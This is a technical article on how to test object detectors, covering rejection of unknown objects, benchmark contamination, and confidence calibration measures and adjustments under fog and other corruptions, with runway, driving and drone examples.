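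The developer also needs an uncertainty threshold above which the detector rejects an image. To avoid using the test images, Oksuz and colleagues set the threshold on validation images, blacking out the labelled objects to create stand-ins for unknown images. With this threshold, Faster R-CNN accepted 95 percent of the ordinary images and rejected 82 percent of the unknown ones. A threshold chosen only to accept 95 percent of the validation images rejected 72 percent of the unknown ones.

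### The combined score

The framework's overall score, Detection Awareness Quality (DAQ), is the harmonic mean of three parts:

DAQ = 3 / (1/BA + 1/IDQ + 1/IDQ_T)

BA, or balanced accuracy, is the harmonic mean of the share of ordinary images accepted and the share of unknown images rejected. IDQ measures the quality of the boxes on ordinary images, and IDQ_T measures it on corrupted images. Each is the harmonic mean of 1 minus a detection error and 1 minus a calibration error that accounts for how well the boxes fit.

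The detection error is the Localisation-Recall-Precision error (LRP):

LRP = (N_FP + N_FN + Σ(1 − q)) / (N_FP + N_FN + N_TP), with q = (IoU − τ) / (1 − τ)

The sum runs over the true positives, and τ, the lowest IoU that counts as a match, is 0.1 in the framework. The runway example has two false positives, one miss, and two true positives with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.62. These have q values of 0.87 and 0.58, so the LRP is (2 + 1 + 0.13 + 0.42) / 5, or 0.71. Unlike mAP, LRP penalises every low-confidence false box that the detector keeps, so the developer has to choose a sensible confidence threshold.

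The table gives the results in percent.

| Detector | DAQ | BA | IDQ | IDQ_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: Faster R-CNN | 39.7 | 87.7 | 38.5 | 26.2 |
| General: Rank & Sort R-CNN | 41.2 | 88.9 | 39.7 | 27.5 |
| General: ATSS | 41.4 | 87.8 | 39.7 | 27.8 |
| General: Deformable DETR | 43.5 | 88.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Driving: Faster R-CNN | 43.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 |
| Driving: ATSS | 44.7 | 85.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 |

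The low scores come mainly from the detection error, which was 72 to 75 percent on ordinary images and 82 to 84 percent on corrupted ones. All these detectors are now old, so their ranking matters less than how the score behaves.

A harmonic mean is meant to give a low score to a detector that fails badly in one respect, but it also means that DAQ changes little when its largest part changes. For the driving Faster R-CNN, one point of IDQ_T changes DAQ about ten times as much as one point of BA. ATSS therefore has the highest DAQ in the driving comparison, although it wrongly accepted 22 percent of the unknown images, against 12 percent for Faster R-CNN. Similarly, the better rejection threshold raised the general Faster R-CNN's DAQ by only 0.6 points, while calibrating its confidence scores raised it by 2.6. A developer who worries most about unknown objects should compare the parts and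 set a minimum for each.

### Whether a single box can be out of distribution

Earlier tests measured whether a detector could tell if each box contained a known or an unknown object. Oksuz and colleagues argue that this distinction is unclear. Training images contain many unlabelled objects, which the detector learns to treat as background. If COCO images contain flags but no flag labels, a detector that draws no box around a flag is doing what it learned to do. Whether a flag counts as unknown depends on whether flags appeared in the training images, and nobody can check that without labelling every pixel.

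The usual scoring rule avoids the problem by labelling whole images. The definition is clear for an image, which is OOD if it contains no object from the known classes. The rule counts every box in an ordinary image as known and every box in an OOD image as unknown, so two boxes around identical flags can have opposite labels.

This definition leaves out the most common situation, in which known and unknown objects appear together. None of the 110,000 unknown images contains a pedestrian or a car, so a detector could do very well on them and still give no warning of an unknown object in a mixed scene. A score based on the three most confident boxes is likely to fail when a camel stands among ten pedestrians, because all three boxes would be on pedestrians.

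### Separating new, degraded and unknown

Some uncertainty sets vary these difficulties one at a time and then combine them. The SVIRO-Uncertainty dataset does this with synthetic images of a car's rear bench, for which a model has to classify what occupies each of three seats. One training set has only adult passengers and the other also has child and infant seats. There are six test sets:

| Content | Scenes |
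|---|---|
| New adults | 2,617 |
| New child and infant seats | 490 |
| New adults, child seats and infant seats | 896 |
| Unknown everyday objects | 1,622 |
| New adults and unknown objects | 1,421 |
| New adults, new seats and unknown objects | 1,676 |

The model should confidently classify an adult it has not seen before, but it should be uncertain about a washing machine on the back seat. Without the first three test sets, a model could score well by raising an alert at anything unfamiliar. A runway detector could do the same by raising an alert at every new airport, so its uncertainty set should include some new airports in clear weather. SVIRO-Uncertainty does not test detection, because the seats are always in the same places and the model does not have to locate anything.

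Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, combine weather with unknown objects. Their synthetic street scenes include 3,420 training images in normal weather, without nine kinds of object, such as bicycles, cows and garbage bags. The 6,501 test images form seven groups:

| Weather | Without unknown objects | With unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 551 | 1,668 |
| Normal, sun overhead | 102 | none |
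| Moderate fog, rain or snow | 605 | 1,552 |
| Heavy fog, rain or snow | 602 | 1,421 |

Heavy weather lowered a Faster R-CNN detector's mAP much more than unknown objects did. Its mAP was 39.9 on the normal images, 35.9 with unknown objects, 14.0 in heavy weather and 12.4 with both.

Weather also made unknown objects harder to recognise as unknown. Franchi and colleagues tested this on models that label every pixel, measuring the AUROC for separating pixels of known objects from those of unknown objects. The table gives results for one of these models, DeepLab v3+, with three ways of estimating uncertainty.

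| Estimate | Normal weather | Moderate weather | Heavy weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Dropout | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ensemble | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Dropout performed slightly worse than the other methods in normal weather but clearly better in bad weather. A developer who tested unknown objects only in normal weather would have chosen the ensemble. With a second model, SegFormer, the ensemble was again narrowly the best method in normal weather, and dropout was again the best in bad weather.

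Franchi and colleagues intended the weather images to test uncertainty in the image and the unknown objects to test uncertainty in the model. The separation is imperfect because the training images contain no bad weather, just as they contain no unknown objects. Heavy snow hides objects and also differs from the training images, so high uncertainty in snow could be of either kind.

PeSOTIF, a set of 1,126 difficult traffic scenes, tests alerts on individual objects. Its developers took the scenes from their own experiments, accident videos and existing datasets. Experienced drivers marked 2,555 "key" objects that the conditions make hard to recognise, such as a person lying on the road, and left 2,778 others as normal. The test measures the share of key objects that trigger an alert (alert coverage) and the share of alerts that are unnecessary (false alert rate).

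With an ensemble of five YOLOv5 detectors, a strict alert threshold covered 53.7 percent of the key objects, with a false alert rate of 9.4 percent. A looser threshold raised coverage to 90.0 percent and false alerts only to 10.8 percent. The developers chose the looser threshold from these same results, so both of its figures are probably a little optimistic. The 90.0 percent figure also probably leaves out objects that none of the five networks found, because the ensemble's average recall on the set was only 0.29.

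A much larger share of alerts would be false on the road, where hard-to-recognise objects are rarer. Nearly half the objects in PeSOTIF are these key objects, and the figures imply that about 10 percent of the normal objects triggered an alert. If only 1 object in 100 were a key object, 10,000 objects would produce about 90 justified alerts and 990 unnecessary ones, so more than 90 percent of the alerts would be false. A developer should therefore report false alerts per normal object, or per hour of ordinary operation.

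### Known objects in the "unknown" images

Research on box-level rejection mostly relies on one benchmark, introduced in 2022 with the VOS method. Its detectors learn either the 20 everyday classes of the PASCAL-VOC dataset or the driving classes of BDD100K. The OOD images, which should contain no objects from the known classes, come from COCO and OpenImages, a large collection of labelled photographs.

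Many out-of-distribution (OOD) images contain an object from a known class. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that around 13 percent of the objects detected in the OOD images belong to known classes. If a detector correctly finds a car in such an image, the benchmark counts the box as an error unless the system rejects it.

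Known objects mislabelled as unknown limit how well even a perfect method can score. Evaluators usually set the threshold so that the system accepts 95 percent of known objects, then report the share of supposedly unknown boxes that it also accepts (FPR95). If 130 of 1,000 such boxes are really on known objects, a perfect method accepts 95 percent of those 130 and gets an FPR95 of about 12 percent. Near that level, differences between methods may reflect labelling errors more than the methods themselves.

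The reverse error, in which ordinary images contain unlabelled unknown objects such as camels and penguins, affects the threshold. When a system correctly rejects a camel, that rejection counts towards the 5 percent it is allowed, so the evaluator has to loosen the threshold. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing methods are better than their published scores suggest.

The benchmark also leaves out the unknown objects that the detector ignores, which makes the system look safer than it is. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K produced no box in 59 percent of the OpenImages test images, so AUROC and FPR95 were calculated from only the other 41 percent.

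Montoya and colleagues built a replacement by automatically removing images with labelled known objects, inspecting the rest by hand and adding new images. The resulting set has 7,767 images in three groups. For detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, it has 2,082 images with "near" objects, which resemble a known class, such as a fox or a zebra, and 2,117 with "far" objects. For detectors trained on BDD100K, all 3,568 images count as "farther". The unknown objects are labelled, so the benchmark can count how many the system flags as unknown, assigns to a known class or misses.

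The systems drew no box around most unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues report that they correctly identified, on average, about 14 percent of the near objects and between 3 and 9 percent of the farther ones, depending on the type of method. The systems found near objects more easily but were also more likely to misclassify them as a known class.

In the tests by Oksuz and colleagues, unusual images were the easiest to reject, which seems to contradict this, but the scoring is different. If a detector detects no known object in a picture of a house number, the image-level test scores that as a successful rejection, while the box-level test scores it as an ignored object. The right score depends on whether the object matters. For example, a landing system can ignore an unfamiliar building beside the runway, but not an unfamiliar vehicle on it.

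The same question applies to a remedy from Wu and colleagues, who retrained detectors to treat unknown objects that resemble known ones as background. For a YOLO model trained on BDD100K, this reduced false detections by 91 percent. The retraining helps when the object is harmless, but when it is an animal on the road, it removes a mislabelled box that might have made the driving system brake.

Contamination can also come from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a document benchmark where the model had been trained on the supposedly unknown class. The method under test correctly treated the class as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the data before blaming the method. The paper's check for this leak was positive for only one of 24 standard image-classification dataset pairs, and the researchers had expected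 that pair to be hard for other reasons. Building a test from two separate datasets therefore does not normally cause this leak. Object detection has the further problem that each image contains many objects, any of which may belong to a known class.

### Flagging boxes without relying on size or image source

Even with clean labels, a box-level test can mislead if a system reacts to something other than the object. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, identify box size as one such factor. Their method, PLUM, measures how far the visual features inside a box are from those of the known classes. It then ranks that distance only against known objects whose boxes are similar in size and match the box in whether they touch the image edge. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with 0.96 confidence. PLUM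 gave the box a rank of 0.002, meaning that hardly any comparable known objects were farther from the known classes.

A single threshold for all boxes, meant to reject 5 percent of known objects, actually rejected between 0 and 36.6 percent in BDD100K, depending on the size and edge group. Comparing each group separately narrowed the range to between 2.6 and 5.8 percent. On PASCAL-VOC, the AUROC rose from 74.2 to 93.0 percent. For a runway detector, a single threshold might reject most of the distant runways simply because they are small, so the developer should report false alerts by distance.

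Lee and colleagues also checked whether PLUM was recognising the source of an image instead of an unknown object. They placed boxes on empty background in known and OOD images, where the AUROC should be 50 percent. In three of four comparisons, it was within 6 points of that. In the fourth, between PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages, it was 73.5 percent, so part of PLUM's 94.5 percent on that pair probably comes from differences between the datasets. This check takes little effort, and any developer who takes unknown objects from a different image source should run it. However, Lee and colleagues used the original benchmark, so the contamination that Wu and colleagues found also affects PLUM's scores.

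### Rejecting images or flagging regions

Researchers have not settled whether a system should reject whole images or flag regions within them. Only an image-level alert can warn of an object that has no box. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tests image-level alerts on photographs of people. It labels an image "unsafe" if a YOLOv8 detector misses anyone in it, and measures how well a separate monitor predicts that label. This definition needs no decision about which objects are unknown, but it is strict. If each image contained four people and the detector had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each one, about a third of images would be unsafe.

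Rejecting a whole image also discards every correct box in it. The general Faster R-CNN in the self-aware framework rejected about 5 percent of ordinary images, which at ten images a second would average one false rejection every two seconds. Flagging regions keeps the boxes in the rest of the image, but a false flag becomes more likely as the number of objects grows. If each known object has an independent 5 percent chance of being falsely flagged, a scene with ten known objects has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false flag. Either kind of system would probably have to combine evidence over several frames before alerting anyone.

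Some methods now attempt both, including *UNI-OOD*, which uses a model trained on images and text. The better choice probably depends on what the system can do with the alert. A flagged region is of little use to a landing system that tracks one runway, because the pilot has to take over if the runway estimate is unreliable. A car can steer around a flagged region and continue, and a mine-clearance team can inspect it.

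A developer can postpone the choice by labelling the uncertainty set for both. This requires images with only known objects, images with only unknown ones, and mixed scenes with a label on every unknown object that matters. The developer can then use the same images to measure the shares of unknown objects that the system flags, mistakes for a known class, and ignores, and the share of images in which it misses a known object without raising any alert.

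## Testing whether confidence scores can be believed

AUROC measures whether wrong boxes tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, but not whether boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90 percent of the time. The confidence values themselves matter when another system acts on them, for example if a landing system returns control to the pilot whenever the estimated chance that the runway box is correct drops below 95 percent.

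### Detection expected calibration error

A detector is calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(the box is correct | its confidence is p) = p

A correct box is a true positive, so the share of correct boxes at a given confidence level is the detector's precision at that level. The detector is calibrated if its confidence equals its precision at every level.

Few boxes have exactly the same confidence, so the evaluator groups boxes with similar scores and compares each group's mean confidence with its precision. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced the usual measure, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE):

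D-ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · | conf_j − prec_j |

Here n_j is the number of boxes in group j, n is the total number of boxes, and conf_j and prec_j are the group's mean confidence and its precision. The example below shows the calculation for 100 boxes in three groups.

| Boxes | Mean confidence | Correct boxes | Precision | Gap | Share of boxes × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
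| 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The D-ECE is 0.09, or 9 if the authors multiply by 100, as many do.

A reliability diagram plots each group's precision against its mean confidence. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the example, the detector is overconfident in the first and third groups.

D-ECE alone doesn't show whether confidence scores are too high or too low, and it can stay low even when a small group of boxes is badly calibrated. Suppose 1 percent of boxes have a mean confidence of 0.97, but half of them are wrong. They add less than 0.005 to the D-ECE, although they may be the boxes that a landing system relies on most.

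### Missed objects and uninformative scores

D-ECE does not account for missed objects, because a missed object has no box and therefore belongs to no group. The detector in the example produced 60 correct boxes. Its D-ECE is 0.09 whether the images contained 60 objects, all of which it found, or 120, half of which it missed.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, confirmed this by adding more and more missed objects to the results of a YOLOv5 detector, whose D-ECE did not change.

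A detector can also get a perfect D-ECE with useless scores. If the detector in the example gave all 100 boxes a confidence of 0.6, its mean confidence would equal its precision and its D-ECE would be 0. But a landing system could not use those scores to tell the reliable boxes from the doubtful ones. A developer therefore needs recall and AUROC alongside D-ECE.

### How the evaluator's choices change the result

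Evaluators usually leave out boxes below a confidence cut-off, often 0.3. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 in the example removes the third group and lowers the D-ECE from 0.09 to about 0.06, although the detector now misses two more objects. The cut-off can also change which detector looks best. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared five detectors, and Rank & Sort R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 and the best at 0.7.

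One recommendation is to choose a confidence threshold for each detector on validation images, then measure accuracy and calibration on the same boxes. Researchers commonly compute average precision (AP) on up to 100 boxes per image but detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) only on those with confidence above 0.3, so the two figures describe different outputs.

The D-ECE depends on the IoU threshold, which determines which boxes count as correct. Suppose 10 of the 40 correct boxes in the top group have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers that group's precision to 0.6 and, if the other groups stay the same, raises the D-ECE to 0.19.

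Averaging the error over several IoU thresholds, as evaluators do with precision for mAP, can give a result that doesn't depend on the detector's confidence. For example, a box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If its confidence is p, its error is 1 − p at the first threshold and p at the second, so the average is 0.5 whatever the value of p. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore advise against such averages.

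The result also depends on the number of groups. In wide groups, errors can cancel out. If half the boxes have a confidence of 0.6 and half 0.8, and both halves have a precision of 0.7, the D-ECE is 0.1 with two groups and 0 with one. Narrow groups can make the D-ECE too high, because the precision of a few boxes varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated detector with ten boxes in each group, all at a confidence of 0.8, would get a D-ECE of about 0.1 on average. With 1,000 boxes in each group, the figure would be about 0.01.

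Grouping by confidence alone can also hide differences in calibration between near and distant runways. If boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are always right for near runways but right only 80 percent of the time for distant ones, an equal mixture looks calibrated. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* groups boxes by confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. But dividing each of these five quantities into five ranges gives 3,125 groups, so 10,000 boxes would average about three per group. A developer of a runway detector would do better to compute D-ECE separately for a few distance bands.

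### Including the overlap

D-ECE gives a box with an IoU of 0.51 the same credit as a perfect one. To include the overlap, Oksuz and colleagues proposed the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) that their self-aware detection framework uses. For each class,

LaECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · | conf_j − prec_j × IoU_j |

where IoU_j is the average IoU of the correct boxes in group j. The final figure is the average over all classes, so common classes do not dominate. If the correct boxes in the example all have an IoU of 0.8, the target confidences become 0.64, 0.48 and 0.08 and the error rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

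Under LaECE, a box just below the IoU threshold should still have zero confidence. Kuzucu and colleagues define a version called LaECE₀ that sets the threshold to zero, so every box should have a confidence equal to its IoU. A car box with an IoU of 0.48 then has a target of 0.48 instead of 0. A companion measure, LaACE₀, averages the difference between confidence and IoU over individual boxes instead of groups.

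With these definitions, a confidence of 0.5 can mean either that the runway is certainly there but the box fits it loosely, or that the box would fit perfectly but there is an even chance that no runway is there. A pilot would want to know which, and a detector with separate outputs for the object's existence and the box's position avoids this ambiguity.

IoU is also a strict target for small objects, such as runways at the start of an approach. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that IoU fails for tiny people in infrared images taken from drones, and replaces it with a similarity measure meant to be independent of object size.

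### Estimating the error without groups

*Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) expresses the different definitions of calibration with one formula. It gives each box a correctness value z between 0 and 1. If z is 1 above an IoU threshold and 0 below it, calibration has the same meaning as in D-ECE. If z is the IoU itself, confidence has to match overlap. The evaluator can also choose something in between, such as a value that rises gradually from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at a perfect fit.

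They then replace the groups with a kernel-density estimate. For each box v with confidence s_v, the evaluator averages the correctness of all the other boxes, giving more weight to those with similar confidence:

error = (1/n) Σ_v | Σ_{u≠v} k(s_v, s_u) z_u / Σ_{u≠v} k(s_v, s_u) − s_v |

The kernel k is large when two confidences are close and small when they are far apart. A box with a confidence of 0.79 therefore counts when the evaluator assesses one at 0.81, even if a group boundary would have separated them. The estimate approaches the true calibration error as the number of boxes grows, and developers can also minimise it during training. But the evaluator must choose the kernel's width, which has an effect similar to the width of the groups, and the estimate still ignores missed objects.

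### Counting missed objects

Conde and colleagues include missed objects by treating each one as an object detected with zero confidence. Their quadratic global calibration score (QGC) is

QGC = Σ_correct (1 − p)² + Σ_wrong p² + N_missed

where p is the confidence of each box. In the example, the boxes contribute 18.3, so the QGC is 18.3 if there were 60 objects and 78.3 if there were 120. They use a sum because a detector could lower an average by adding many false boxes with very low confidence. Two detectors' scores are therefore comparable only on the same images.

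The squared terms come from the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that it is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. Unlike D-ECE, it also penalises uninformative scores. The average per box is 0.183 for the detector in the example and 0.24 for the version that gives every box a confidence of 0.6. When all boxes in a group have the same confidence, the average splits into two parts:

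Brier score = Σ_j (n_j / n)(conf_j − prec_j)² + Σ_j (n_j / n) prec_j (1 − prec_j)

The first part measures miscalibration and is 0.013 in the example. The second part is 0.17 in the example, and it is lower when the scores separate correct boxes from wrong ones. With both reported, a developer can judge whether adjusting the scores would help much.

Adding missed objects makes the total harder to interpret. With 120 objects, the missed ones contribute 60 of the 78.3 points, so the QGC mainly reflects poor recall. Conde and colleagues found that the QGC improved along with mAP across five sizes of YOLOv5. It is a useful overall score, but a high value doesn't show that a detector's confidence is misleading.

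They also adapted D-ECE by counting missed objects as false positives with a confidence of 1, which belong to the highest confidence group. The expected global calibration error (EGCE) replaces that group's precision with

δ = correct boxes / (correct boxes + wrong boxes + missed objects)

and adds up the gaps in all groups, each multiplied by the number of boxes in the group. If the group at 0.9 is the highest, 60 missed objects raise the EGCE in the example from 9 to 30.8. But Conde and colleagues used 15 groups, the highest of which starts at 0.933. No box in the example reaches it, so the published formula multiplies the gap by zero and the missed objects add nothing. A cautious detector could therefore miss objects without affecting its EGCE.

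*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) averages the Brier score over real objects instead of boxes, and gives a missed object the maximum penalty. This makes scores comparable between detectors that return different numbers of boxes. However, a confident box on an empty taxiway appears to go unpenalised because it matches no real object, so a developer would have to report false alarms separately.

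All these scores need labels to count missed objects. In operation, a car planning to drive through a gap needs the probability that the gap is empty, and *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors don't provide one. Adjusting the confidence scores reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002 for test regions of one fixed size, but at other sizes the error returned to roughly its original level. Region size matters because small chances of an object add up over an area. If each of 1,000 pixels had an independent 99.9 percent chance of being empty, the whole region would have only a 37 percent chance of being empty.

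### Adjusting scores after training

Developers can often correct confidence scores without retraining the detector. They run it on the calibration set, compare its scores with how often its detections are correct, and fit a function that adjusts each raw score to match that rate more closely.

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T. It converts a confidence p to log-odds, divides by T, and converts back:

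p′ = σ( ln(p / (1 − p)) / T )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. In the example, T = 1.6 lowers 0.9 to the correct value of 0.80, but it also raises 0.3 to 0.37, although only 10 percent of those boxes are correct. Temperature scaling can't correct overconfidence at both ends of the scale.

Platt scaling also has a shift, b:

p′ = σ( a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b )

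A negative b lowers all the scores, which suits a detector that is overconfident throughout. Histogram binning replaces each score with the precision of its group. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so a box never ends up below one with a lower raw score. In the example, it would convert 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1.

The flexible methods need more calibration data. The 0.1 in the example comes from 2 correct boxes out of 20, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. With a few hundred boxes, Platt scaling may therefore be safer than isotonic regression.

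The developer should fit the calibration function to the detector's final boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's class probabilities were underconfident before the clean-up steps and overconfident after them. A function fitted to the earlier boxes would have raised final scores that needed lowering.

Adjustment corrects scores for groups of boxes. Two boxes with the same class and raw score get the same new score, even if one is on a runway and the other on a road. After Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested, its confidence still differed from the IoU by an average of 19 percentage points per box. Adjustment also cannot recover an object the detector did not box.

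### Whether training-time methods do better

Other methods change the training itself, usually by adding a penalty for miscalibration. Their developers reported better results than temperature scaling. Kuzucu and colleagues compared several of these methods with adjustments fitted to suitable data, all on Deformable DETR detectors. The table shows their results on COCO, multiplied by 100, with a cut-off of 0.3. *Cal-DETR* (2023) introduced the training-time method that performed best.

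| Method | D-ECE | LaECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR, during training | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

The adjustments clearly did better on the measure Kuzucu and colleagues fitted them for, but those fitted for D-ECE gave a worse LaECE than no calibration. Before fitting anything, the developer therefore has to decide whether the score should represent the chance that a box is correct or its overlap with the ground-truth box.

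Earlier comparisons put confidence adjustments at a disadvantage by fitting them to images from a different dataset than the test images. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Objects365 and tested it on COCO, the D-ECE was 14.2, worse than without calibration. When they fitted it to COCO images instead, the D-ECE fell to 1.3.

Some of the apparent benefit of training-time calibration also came from undertrained baselines. Researchers had trained detectors on Cityscapes for as few rounds as on COCO, even though Cityscapes has only about 3,000 training images. The ordinary detector had a D-ECE of 13.8, compared with 8.4 for Cal-DETR. With four times as many rounds and larger images, the ordinary detector's D-ECE fell to 2.9 and Cal-DETR's to 4.0.

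Isotonic regression also reduced calibration error in other detector designs. Across 14 detectors, LaECE₀ ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 before adjustment and from 6.7 to 8.9 afterwards. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) likewise found large improvements for every detector and dataset it tested, and isotonic regression performed better than Platt scaling.

Training-time methods may still help with problems that rescaling can't fix. *Correctness Metric Matters* accepts the results of Kuzucu and colleagues but argues that a poor definition of correctness harms training before the scores are adjusted. For a runway detector, the simplest sensible approach is to train normally, adjust the scores, and try a special training method only if the remaining error is too large.

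### Falling accuracy and worsening calibration

Fog can make a detector less accurate without making its confidence misleading. Suppose a detector in clear air returns 100 boxes for 100 runways, each with confidence 0.9, and 90 are correct. In fog it returns 40 boxes for the same runways, each with confidence 0.5, and 20 are correct. Recall falls from 90 to 20 percent, but the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is 0 in both cases because confidence equals precision.

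Suppose a second detector still returns 100 boxes with 0.9 confidence in fog, but only 60 are correct. It finds three times as many runways as the first detector, yet its D-ECE is 0.3 and a landing system would accept many wrong boxes. The developer needs recall, precision and mean confidence for each condition to tell these failures apart.

Real detectors show both patterns. The table gives results from Kuzucu and colleagues for Deformable DETR, trained separately on COCO and Cityscapes. LRP is the detection error used in the self-aware framework. Lower values are better in every column.

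| Test images | LRP | LaECE₀, unadjusted | LaECE₀, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 57.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| COCO with corruptions | 71.5 | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| Objects365 | 72.0 | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes | 57.2 | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes with corruptions | 80.2 | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Cityscapes with simulated fog | 69.4 | 18.5 | 10.0 |

Fog raised the detection error on Cityscapes by 12 points, while the calibration error before adjustment fell slightly. The corrupted COCO images and Objects365 were almost equally difficult for the detector, but its calibration error after adjustment was much higher on Objects365. Accuracy on new images is therefore a poor predictor of calibration on them.

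*Cal-DETR* also reports D-ECE both rising and falling for an ordinary detector trained on Cityscapes. In simulated fog, the detector's AP fell from 26.8 to 17.3 and its D-ECE rose from 13.8 to 19.5. On BDD100K, AP fell further, to 10.2, but D-ECE dropped to 11.7. A developer who looked only at D-ECE would conclude that the detector had improved on BDD100K, where its AP was lowest.

The opposite can also happen. *DrIFT* (Dadboud, Azad and colleagues, 2024) trained a Faster R-CNN detector to find drones against the sky in synthetic winter images taken from the ground. The table shows the detector's results on other images of drones against the sky, with D-ECE given relative to its value on images like the training images.

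| Test images | AP at an IoU of 0.5 | Relative D-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 67.1 | 1 |
| Rain | 75.8 | 31 |
| Snow | 63.0 | 27 |
| Fog | 98.7 | 7 |
| Seen from the air | 35.6 | 8 |
| Real camera images | 9.5 | 6 |

In rain, AP rose while the calibration error (D-ECE) became 31 times as large. On real images, D-ECE rose much less, even though the detector found very little. On real images with trees behind the drones, AP was only 0.1, but D-ECE was about a quarter of its reference value. A detector that gives low confidence to boxes that are almost always wrong is well calibrated, even if it misses nearly every drone.

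The exact ratios are uncertain. Many groups probably contain few boxes, because Dadboud and colleagues grouped boxes by position as well as confidence, and most of their test conditions have only about 300 images. The weather images also show different scenes, and an AP of 98.7 in fog suggests that some of those scenes are easier.

Conde and colleagues observed the same blind spot in a more controlled test, adding increasing noise and blur to ordinary photographs. As the images got worse, the D-ECE of a YOLOv5 detector rose a little and then fell, while their three measures that count missed objects rose steadily, almost doubling on PASCAL VOC. Part of that rise must come from missed objects, so it is evidence of worse performance overall but not necessarily worse calibration.

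Bad weather can also affect the class and the box position differently. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) tested this in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* on traffic images cropped to one object each, so missed objects did not affect the results. Heavy rain harmed classification more than localisation, while heavy fog harmed localisation more. In heavy rain, accuracy could fall below 80 percent and the average box error could exceed 10 pixels. A score that mainly concerns the class may therefore stay reliable in fog while the boxes become too imprecise for the later stages of a landing system. The developer should check class and overlap separately in each condition.

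### Whether an adjustment still works in new conditions

An adjustment to confidence scores fitted in clear weather applies the same correction in fog. If boxes scored 0.9 have a precision of 0.8 in clear weather, the developer lowers their score to 0.8. If boxes with the same original score have a precision of only 0.5 in fog, the adjusted score is still 0.3 too high.

In Kuzucu and colleagues' results, the benefit of recalibration depends on the distribution shift. Isotonic regression fitted to ordinary Cityscapes images nearly halved the calibration error in simulated fog, but an adjustment fitted to COCO slightly raised the error on Objects365. Conde and colleagues found that histogram binning lowered D-ECE on ordinary images but improved none of their measures on heavily degraded ones.

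In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied two detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around road users and objects such as traffic cones. One used six cameras and the other a laser scanner (LiDAR). The researchers fitted confidence adjustments on 40 percent of the clean validation data, then tested them on clean data and on data with ten kinds of corruption at three severities. A box counted as correct if its centre was close enough to the real object's centre. The table shows D-ECE averaged over classes and over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60.

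| Adjustment | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, clean | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic, same for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, same for all classes, density-aware | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Isotonic, separate for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic, separate for each class, density-aware | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

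The density-aware versions also account for how closely the detector's internal features for a box resemble those of correct detections in the training data. They can change the correction for a box whose features are unusual.

Every adjustment to the confidence scores worked less well on corrupted data. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary adjustments became nearly as bad as no adjustment, which is roughly true for the camera detector with one function for all classes, but not for all their results. With a separate function for each class, the error on corrupted LiDAR data was 7.1, compared with 22.5 without adjustment.

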